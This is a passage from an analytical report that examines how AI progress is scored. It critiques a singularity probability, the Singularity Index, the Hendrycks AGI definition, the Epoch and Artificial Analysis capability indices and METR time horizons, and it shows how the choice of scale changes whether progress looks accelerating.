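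The final values for the nine classes are 92.3 percent for holism, more than 99 percent for each of the next five, 50 percent each for proactivity and overcoming contradictions, and 60 percent for resolving ambiguity. Their average is 83 percent, which Lara and colleagues report as the probability of the singularity.

### What the milestones can support

A class without evidence stays at 50 percent, so a table with no milestones would average 50 percent. This value adds to the score as if it were partial success, although 50 percent is a common way to express ignorance about a yes-or-no question. The average also depends on which empty classes the table includes. It would be 93 percent without the two classes that have no evidence, and 72 percent if those two counted as zero (own calculation).

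The table includes only successes. Under Bayes' rule, a failure that was four times as likely if AI lacked holism would bring that column back down from 92 to 75 percent (own calculation). Lara and colleagues call their result a snapshot and want to add more evidence, for example from music and literature. If they add only successes, the score can never fall. It also can't rise by more than 17 points, which leaves very little room between programs that played board games in 2017 and a machine that surpasses human intelligence.

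Some of the successes are weak evidence for the ability they are meant to support. Lara and colleagues quote the mathematician George Pólya's rule that a confirmed prediction adds almost nothing to a hypothesis if people would have expected the result anyway. Yet Deep Blue raises the search for purposes from 50 to 75 percent. Its engineers gave it the purpose of winning at chess, and it could have beaten Kasparov whether or not machines can look for purposes of their own. By Pólya's rule, the factor should have been close to 1 instead of 3.

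The calculation also counts related evidence more than once. AlphaGo raises six of the nine classes and AlphaZero raises five. Within problem-solving, they together multiply the odds by about 51 (own calculation). Multiplying the factors is correct only if AlphaZero's success would be just as informative to someone who already knew about AlphaGo's. Lara and colleagues count the two separately because AlphaZero learned without human games. That difference adds some evidence, but both programs came from DeepMind and played Go.

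### What the 83 percent is a probability of

Lara and colleagues label the figure the mean probability of the singularity. In their conclusions, they call it the probability that AGI will come true, without giving a date. Neither description fits an average of nine separate probabilities.

Suppose first that each column gives the probability that AI already has one ability, and that AGI requires all nine. If the abilities are independent, the probability of having them all is the product of the final values, about 14 percent. If they are not independent, it could be higher, but no higher than the probability of the least certain ability, 50 percent (own calculation). So 83 percent is impossible on this reading. The product is also flawed, because adding another empty class would halve it.

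The columns could instead be read as nine bodies of evidence for a single claim, that AGI will one day exist. Bayes' rule would then require multiplying the odds from all nine columns, which gives about a billion billion to one (own calculation). Some games, a quiz show and a mathematical proof don't justify that much certainty. The result is absurdly high because the factors are too large and the same milestones are counted several times.

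An average is meaningful if each column is the probability that AI already has one ability. The nine values add up to 7.5, so AI would be expected to have 7.5 of the nine abilities, or 83 percent of them. This figure does not measure how likely AI is to acquire the rest. It is doubtful even as a share of the list, because Lara and colleagues conclude that AI has nearly all the pieces of AGI but lacks something to integrate them, yet they define holism as integrating simpler parts and put it at 92 percent.

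### The Singularity Index

Caruso (2026), an author and researcher on cyber warfare and AI, proposed a score in *Frontier Watch* that depends on a panel's judgement instead of a list of milestones. He distrusts forecasts by people who profit when others believe them. One of his examples is Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank. In 2024, Son put superintelligence about ten years away. By mid-2026 he put it about two years away, and said he had deliberately overstated the first figure.

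The Singularity Index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence. Caruso describes the score as the share of the distance already covered. It combines measurements of what leading systems can do with experts' scores in five domains:

- the most advanced reasoning, which has the largest weight;
- the trajectory of capability;
- autonomy and self-direction;
- recursive improvement;
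- infrastructure and computing power.

Two further subjects, governance and strategic competition, appear beside the index as context but do not affect it. Caruso's announcement does not give the numerical weights. The largest of the five weights must be above 20 percent, but it could be much higher. If experts scored reasoning at 0.8 and every other domain at 0.3, the index would be 0.42 with a weight of 24 percent on reasoning and 0.60 with a weight of 60 percent (own illustration).

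A share of distance needs a starting point and an end point. Caruso admits that the end point is "not crisply operationalized", meaning that he doesn't specify what observation would show that AI had reached it. He doesn't define the starting point either. Suppose a capability scale put the start at 40, today's systems at 70 and superintelligence at 100. AI would then have covered half of the distance. If superintelligence were at 160, the share would be a quarter, and if the start were at 0 and the end at 100, it would be 70 percent (own illustration). Experts who picture different end points can therefore give different scores even if they agree completely about what today's systems can do.

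Another problem is that only some of the domains describe how far AI has progressed. Trajectory is closer to a speed, and computing power is a resource for making progress. A driver can't work out how much of a journey is over by averaging the distance covered with the car's speed and the fuel in the tank. If AI kept improving but more slowly than before, experts might lower their score for trajectory, and the index could fall even though AI had moved closer to the end point.

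### The panel behind the index

Respondents score the domains independently, without group discussion, so that one confident person can't sway the others. Caruso publishes the median and spread of the answers, and updates the index only after a complete round, which he calls a wave. He promises not to publish a reading until at least ten qualified people have responded.

Ten experts is a low minimum. Even if they were a random sample of all qualified experts, a 98 percent confidence interval for the median of all qualified experts' answers would run from the second-lowest answer in the sample to the second-highest (own calculation). If those two answers were 0.2 and 0.7, the data would hardly narrow down the median.

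The panel will not be a random sample, and Caruso regards the selection of experts as the main unsolved problem. Suppose six members answer 0.7 and four answer 0.2, which makes the median 0.7. If two sceptics replace two of the optimists, the median drops to 0.2 although no one has changed their mind (own illustration). Changes between waves will be hard to interpret unless most of the panel stays the same.

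In July 2026 a preliminary reading was public, but Caruso was still assembling the first full wave. He called the pool of respondents small and did not say how many people the reading was based on. In a later call for panelists, *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability*, Q16 PBC, the company behind the index, scheduled the first full cycle for 1 to 31 October, after a practice round in September. The company does not appear to have published the result of a complete wave.

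The call excludes employees of the AI laboratories that the panel assesses. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it also rules out the people who know most about unreleased models. Caruso discloses that he has a financial stake in Q16, which gives away the basic reading and sells the underlying analysis. He argues that this gives him a reason to be accurate and no reason to favour any particular date. He is probably right about the date, but a business that sells analysis also benefits from attention, and a dramatic reading attracts more of it.

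### Ten human abilities at 10 percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more concrete end point. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score runs from 0 to 100 percent, with 100 percent meaning AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over many decades by factor analysis. This method looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long lists of words, for example, the two tests may draw on a common ability. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author, had listed 16 broad abilities in the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that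 the group left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two of OpenAI's models.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
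| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

New kinds of input and output account for 12 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 (own calculation). Visual and auditory processing added 10 points, and working-memory tasks that go beyond text added 2. GPT-4 got no points for images or sound because it could not process them. Three domains did not improve, and two of those are about memory.

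Storage means learning something new and keeping it. Test items include recalling yesterday's conversation, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a preference the user stated earlier. Both models scored zero on storage. Retrieval means accessing what is already stored. Both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency, the quick production of ideas and words, and none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as facts.

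Users can partly work around these gaps by pasting a whole set of documents into a model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, or by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not treat them as real memory. They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. If external notes earned full marks for storage and a search tool did the same for avoiding hallucinations, GPT-5 would have scored 71 percent instead of 57 percent (own calculation).

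According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the theory keeps the list of domains stable because the people proposing the definition can't revise the theory to suit themselves. They still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what to allow as memory, how to weight the domains and how to combine the scores. Factor analysis identifies abilities that vary together among people, but it doesn't show how many points each should be worth in a machine. McGrew's list, for instance, treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues counted them as two, which gave long-term memory 20 points instead of 10.

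"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten domains equally to reward breadth, and accepts that other weights could be reasonable. It also warns that the total could be misleading, because a system could score 90 percent with no ability to store memories and be badly impaired by a form of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

The scoring leaves room for judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but no fixed set of questions produces a score automatically. Anyone can test and grade a model using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers, and it keeps the definition from becoming obsolete when one test does. But two graders can reach different totals for the same model, so a difference of a few points between models may come from the grader.

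Both models are now old, and the 57 percent score doesn't describe the best systems of 2026. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has launched a dashboard that uses the definition to track the industry's progress towards AGI, according to its newsletter *AISN 66*. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its AI scores from the original table.

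### Three meanings of a percentage

Lara and colleagues present their percentage as a probability, Caruso his as a share of distance, and Hendrycks and colleagues theirs as a share of abilities. These measures can differ widely. A climber may have covered 80 percent of the route and have nine of the ten skills the climb requires, yet have only a 5 percent chance of reaching the summit because a storm is coming (own illustration). Because the percentages measure different things, the fall from 83 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2025 does not mean that AI went backwards.

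None of the three can be converted into another without further assumptions. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 after about two years, and forecasting that the remaining 43 points would take about three more years assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. The score for long-term storage did not rise at all in those two years. Even a reliable measure of how much of the distance has been covered would not give a date, because the last tenth might take longer than all the rest.

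The three figures also differ in how they could be proved wrong. Lara and colleagues set no deadline, so the absence of AGI in 2050 or 2100 would not refute their 83 percent. A value of 0.5 on the Singularity Index can't be checked until someone defines both ends of the scale. The AGI score is easier to test, because a critic who doubts GPT-5's 4 points for visual processing can give the model the same tasks and score it again.

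That makes it the best of the three as a measurement, but it measures AGI, not the singularity. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define superintelligence and "recursive AI", which improves itself without human researchers. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI could come before or after AGI. A system could therefore score 100 percent without being able to run an AI laboratory, and a system that could run one might still lose points for rhythm or reaction time.

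## Capability indices built from benchmark results

Hendrycks and colleagues published AGI scores for only two models. To test whether AI progress is speeding up, researchers need one measure that covers many models over several years. Benchmark results are the obvious source for such a measure, but no single benchmark stays useful for that long.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

A benchmark saturates when the leading models answer almost every question correctly, because its scores then no longer separate them. According to Epoch AI, this usually takes one to three years. A hard new test, in contrast, fails to separate weaker models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

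When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated.

Models also have scores on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is 19 percent of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs (own calculation). A plain average of each model's available scores would favour models tested on easier benchmarks.

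### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a capability index that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method in their paper. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work. The formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This link function is the logistic curve, which here runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates models well but only over a narrow range.

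The idea comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues instead use the average score on a whole benchmark, because results for single questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its influence, even though the questions stayed the same.

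Solving the formula for the gap gives C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where s is the score. The Stanford lab applies the same conversion to its economic shares. On a benchmark of slope 1, a model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below the difficulty and a model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above it, so the two are 3 units apart. On a benchmark of slope 2, models with the same scores would be 1.5 units apart (own calculation). Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability depends on the logistic curve, which is an assumption.

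An example made up for this report shows how the method joins tests that do not overlap. Model A took only test 1, model C took only test 2, and model B took both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and test 1 has a difficulty of 0.

1. On test 1, A scores 27 percent and B scores 88 percent, so A's capability is −1 and B's is 2.
2. On test 2, B scores 12 percent. That puts B 2 units below the difficulty of test 2, which must therefore be 4.
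3. C scores 50 percent on test 2, so C's capability is also 4.

C is 5 units above A, although they have no test in common. The curve also predicts that C would score 98 percent on test 1 and A less than 1 percent on test 2.

In practice the slopes are also unknown, and estimating the slope of test 2 requires a second model that took both tests. If a model one unit stronger than B scored 27 percent on test 2, the slope would be 1. If it scored 50 percent, the slope would be 2, and C would be only 4 units above A.

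Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They leave out models with three or fewer benchmark results, because such models do little to connect the tests. The published index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

### Units and margins of error

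Someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because the scores alone do not determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 index points, and WinoGrande's difficulty would be about 87 on the index (own calculation). The index has no maximum, and its zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean that it is 15 percent more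 capable.

Epoch AI refits the whole index each time new data arrive, so old scores can change. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one, although the model had not changed.

In their paper, Ho and colleagues show the uncertainty in a model's estimated capability by moving that estimate until the total error of the fit rises by 5 percent. For the published index, Epoch AI reports 90 percent intervals and estimates the uncertainty of its trends from 500 random resamplings of the data. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An obscure model from 2023, a small version of StableLM, scores 54.3, with an interval from 32.6 to 71.8.

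The intervals also depend on the choice of anchors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the anchors, and they have no intervals because Epoch AI sets their scores by definition. GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. If Claude Fable 5 replaced GPT-5 as an anchor, it would have no interval and GPT-5 would have one.

### The frontier in 2026

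Epoch AI's trend page uses data from 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of it, about a quarter of the width of their intervals, so the order of these four models is uncertain. Epoch AI's later page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 for that model.

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leading models without this feature gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the faster trend to 13 models that each had the highest score when released. On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra began rolling out, the trend stood at 165.3, with a 90 percent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The new model's score was slightly above the trend line but well within the expected range. The trend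 value for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

These figures help explain why benchmarks saturate so quickly. In an earlier edition of the index, GPT-5 nano had 138.8 points and GPT-5 mini had 142.0. They scored 8 percent and 19 percent on FrontierMath. If the logistic curve through these two results holds for other models, a rise from 8 to 92 percent requires about 15.5 more index points. At 14 points a year, that takes about 13 months (own calculation).

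With a long series, researchers can also look for a break in the trend, as the proposed thresholds on the speed of AI research require. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier and estimated from the data the date where they meet. That date was April 2024, and progress afterward was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of their threshold of a twofold increase.

Ho and colleagues tested this method on simulated data. When progress in all models suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent of the time in the worst conditions. If progress really accelerated in one period out of ten, fewer than one alarm in four would be correct (own calculation). They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further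 study.

They also use the index to estimate algorithmic progress, which helps determine how strongly AI research accelerates itself. Within a family of models that share the same training recipe, capability rises by about 0.168 units for each e-fold (2.72-fold) increase in training compute. Better algorithms raise frontier capability by about 0.297 units a year at fixed compute. A year of algorithmic progress therefore raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate is very uncertain, because the three model families give factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the combined confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. That range includes most of the values that would decide whether the research loop sustains itself.

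### The Artificial Analysis index

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler composite index, a weighted average of tests that it chooses and runs itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, in four categories weighted at 25 percent each.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% |
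| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt | Hard physics problems | 10% |
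| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for avoiding false answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 difficult questions | 10% |

In an example given by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The average of these four scores is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

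AA-Briefcase gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, instead of a percentage. Judges compare submissions in pairs, and their choices determine the rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to the index, and each further 100 rating points add 0.75 (own calculation). Elo ratings can change when new competitors join, so Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when adding the model to the index.

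Within one version, this index has an advantage over Epoch AI's because every model takes the same tests under standard conditions, so the comparison does not depend on filling in missing results. But scores from different versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1 in August and 51 on version 4.3 a month later. Version 4.3 had a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and an additional test, AutomationBench-AA. The highest published score fell from 63 to 53, although two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had come out in the meantime.

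Artificial Analysis could avoid this by retesting old models, but that costs money, and companies withdraw old models. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI, switched to Epoch AI's index in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index scored only the newest models, so the dashboard could no longer use it to show progress since 2023.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

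METR also fits a logistic curve, but it measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. For each model, the probability of success on a task is

1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human working time, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon and β is the slope. A model whose horizon is four hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take people four hours. If its odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long (β = 1), it succeeds on 67 percent of two-hour tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is then one hour (own illustration).

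The main advantage of METR's time horizon over Epoch AI's index is that hours have a meaning outside the data. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

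By May, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails. If a suite's ten longest tasks each took people 16 hours, then with the slope above, a model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 6.7 of them on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon would complete 8. Chance typically moves either number by more than 1, so results on these tasks would barely distinguish the two models (own calculation). METR also described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June as not robust, and it had added no newer measurement by early September.

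Ho and colleagues found that Epoch AI's method predicts time horizons fairly well. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. Their formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points on the published index (own calculation), close to the 5 points that Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 points above GPT-5, which implies a horizon of about 20 hours at 5 points per doubling (own calculation). METR's tasks cannot confirm that figure because it exceeds their 16-hour limit.

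### Problems with the scores themselves

An index can be no better than the scores it uses, which depend partly on the harness, the software that presents the test to the model and manages its tools and memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. On a benchmark of slope 1, these scores would be 6.4 units apart, more than twice the gap between 27 and 88 percent (own calculation).

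The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score for comparisons with other models. The higher score is still informative, since customers may also use the model with OpenAI's memory features. But it is misleading to mix the two kinds of score, for example by comparing one company's model in its best harness with another's in a standard one. Epoch AI runs some tests itself with a consistent setup, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores from outside sources generally come from different setups. Companies can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards only partly reduce the resulting bias.

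Some benchmarks contain faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that Ho and colleagues used in their fit. It covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests always rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula would place that programmer's ability only 1.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty (own calculation). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores.

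Mathematics tests contain faulty problems too. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems. A faulty problem that every model fails mainly makes the benchmark look harder and has less effect on the ranking of models. But it can make progress look slower near the top of the scale, where faulty problems make up most of what remains unsolved.

### Order and reach

Despite these problems, the indices cover a wider range of ability than any single test could. Epoch AI's trend page lists LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, at 96 points and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. With the slope estimated above, LLaMA-7B would solve about one FrontierMath problem in eight million (own calculation), so the test could not distinguish it from a model that knew no mathematics. The index can place it because other models' results link the easy tests of 2023 to the hard ones of 2026.

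The indices also agree on which models are clearly better. The table compares Epoch AI's scores with those that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1 in June.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, v4.1 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 158.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 149.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 44 | 147.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 151.0 |

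The two indices put eleven of the fifteen possible pairs of these six models in the same order and three in the opposite order, and the remaining pair is tied on the Artificial Analysis index (own calculation). In each of the three reversed pairs, the models are only one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index. Both indices rank the first three models above the last three, even though one is a weighted average of a few tests and the other is a statistical fit to dozens.

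## How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Epoch AI's index and the Artificial Analysis index largely agree on which models are better, but an agreed order cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Gregory Lewis makes this argument at length in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. "Accelerating" and "exponential" compare the sizes of steps, so they require at least an interval scale.
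2. Benchmark results establish little more than the order of the models.
3. The shape of any curve of AI progress therefore depends partly on a scale that somebody chose.

The first premise is a matter of logic. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact. Yearly scores of 10, 20 and 30 look like steady progress, but on an ordinal scale someone could relabel them as 10, 20 and 40, which looks like acceleration, or as 10, 20 and 25, which looks like a slowdown. An interval scale rules this out because it allows only a new unit and a new zero. Growth by a constant percentage also requires a true zero. The series 10, 20, 40 doubles every year, but after adding 10 to each number it grows by 50 percent and then by 67 percent (own illustration).

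The second premise is about evidence. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, where a model that solves half of the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but we can't tell from the scores how much better. Researchers also often compare indices only by how they rank models. *Messier* (2026) built a capability scale from results on individual tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index across 74 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It compared only ranks because the two scales use different benchmarks.

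Two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still give very different estimates of the size of an effect. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services that adjusts for quality. Removing six of the ten benchmarks that anchor its capability scale hardly changed the ranking of 496 models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it halved the typical estimated effect of capability on price, which depends on how far apart the models are on the scale. The capability gain of the models on sale barely changed, so some conclusions about size still held.

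### One record on two scales

Epoch AI lists both its own index scores and METR's 50 percent time horizons for the following OpenAI models. The horizons come from a version of METR's task suite older than Time Horizon 1.1, and the newer models ran with different reasoning settings in the two measurements.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 |
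| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 6.6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 22.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137.3 |

About two thirds of the total gain on the index came before o1's release, while about three quarters of the gain in the horizon, measured in minutes, came after it. Progress from o1 to GPT-5 was 1.3 times as fast as progress from GPT-4 to o1 on the index, 1.7 times as fast on the logarithm of the horizon, and 8 times as fast on the horizon in minutes (own calculation).

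The same progress can look linear on the index and exponential on the horizon because the index rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the horizon. If 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a steady rise of 14 points a year means that the horizon grows sevenfold every year (own calculation).

Lewis uses a pair of Anthropic models to argue that hours can't measure ability in the ordinary sense. METR put the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, a difference of 426 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of ability, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same upgrade is 1.3 doublings of the horizon, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 if GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes (own calculation).

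On any exponential curve that starts near zero, the latest doubling adds as much as all earlier growth, so the result isn't specific to these two models. Adding a constant to the horizon doesn't change this, since the differences between models stay the same. Lewis admits that uncertainty is large at this end of the scale, and that on METR's 80 percent horizon the upgrade was only 40 percent as large as all earlier progress.

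The example persuades only someone who already believes that the upgrade was modest. A person whose savings rise from $293,000 to $719,000 has gained more than in all the years before, and nobody finds that absurd. If hours of work are the right measure, the upgrade was that large. The example shows that hours and our intuitions about ability are different scales, but not which of them should decide whether AI is accelerating.

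Lewis also suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task may rise exponentially with the task's difficulty. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this idea, since the times vary by multiples more than by fixed amounts. Steady gains in AI ability would then appear as exponential growth in hours because of how people work, regardless of what was happening in AI research.

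### What the link function contributes

On Epoch AI's index, the size of a step depends on the link function, which relates a model's capability to its benchmark score. Suppose four successive models score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent on a benchmark of slope 1. The logistic curve places each model about one unit above the last, so progress looks steady. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the steps would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would seem to slow (own calculation).

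Ho and colleagues fitted both the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent. The straight line explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4 percent. Two other criteria favour the logistic curve, but Ho and colleagues conclude that the line and the curve predict held-out scores about equally well.

Lewis considers the choice between these curves a minor problem, because it would move individual models without changing the overall picture. Index scores correlate with the models' ranks at about 0.97, so even a chart of ranks looks similar. But ranks would be a terrible measure of speed, because a company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one would appear to make a hundred steps of progress.

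A more important assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, someone could replace every capability C with its cube, adjust the curves to match, and get exactly the same predicted scores. The scores would then determine only the order of the models. Requiring every curve to be logistic also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps in capability between models.

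Researchers can sometimes test such a requirement against data. Lewis gives the example of chess ratings, which switched from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. The two curves differ most at the extremes, where results on AI benchmarks are noisy.

The scale also affects whether developers with little computing power seem to be catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that scores on a fixed benchmark will converge as everyone approaches 100 percent, even if an underlying capability scale shows no convergence. Suppose two models score 50 and 88 percent on a benchmark of slope 1, and both then gain 3 units of capability. Their scores rise to 95 and 99 percent, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 4, but on the capability scale it remains 2 units (own calculation).

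Forecasts also depend on which curve is fitted to the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's data with three link functions and found that an S-shaped one had by far the smallest error. That curve predicts a plateau in the near future, while METR's exponential keeps rising. But the paper compared the curves on the same data used to fit them, which is a poor test of a forecast, and METR's later figure of at least 16 hours shows no sign of a plateau.

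### The slope test depends on the zero point

The slope test proposed by Jafari and colleagues estimates the feedback exponent p by comparing the logarithm of capability's growth rate with the logarithm of capability. They claim that the result doesn't depend on the benchmark weights or on any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual losses. They base this on a result about adding a constant to the index or multiplying it by one. Multiplying is indeed harmless, but adding a constant changes the slope:

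1. Let J = I + b. Adding b does not change the speed of growth, so dJ/dt = dI/dt.
2. When I rises by 1 percent, J rises by only I/(I + b) percent.
3. The slope measured with J is therefore p(I + b)/I.

For exponential growth, p is 1 and the measured slope is (I + b)/I. At I = 1 and b = 1, the slope is 2, which falsely signals a divergence. If the value of I were growing at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year, an observer who trusted that slope would predict infinite capability in four years. The test can also miss a true divergence. If p is 1.5, the measured slope at I = 1 and b = −0.5 is only 0.75 (own calculation).

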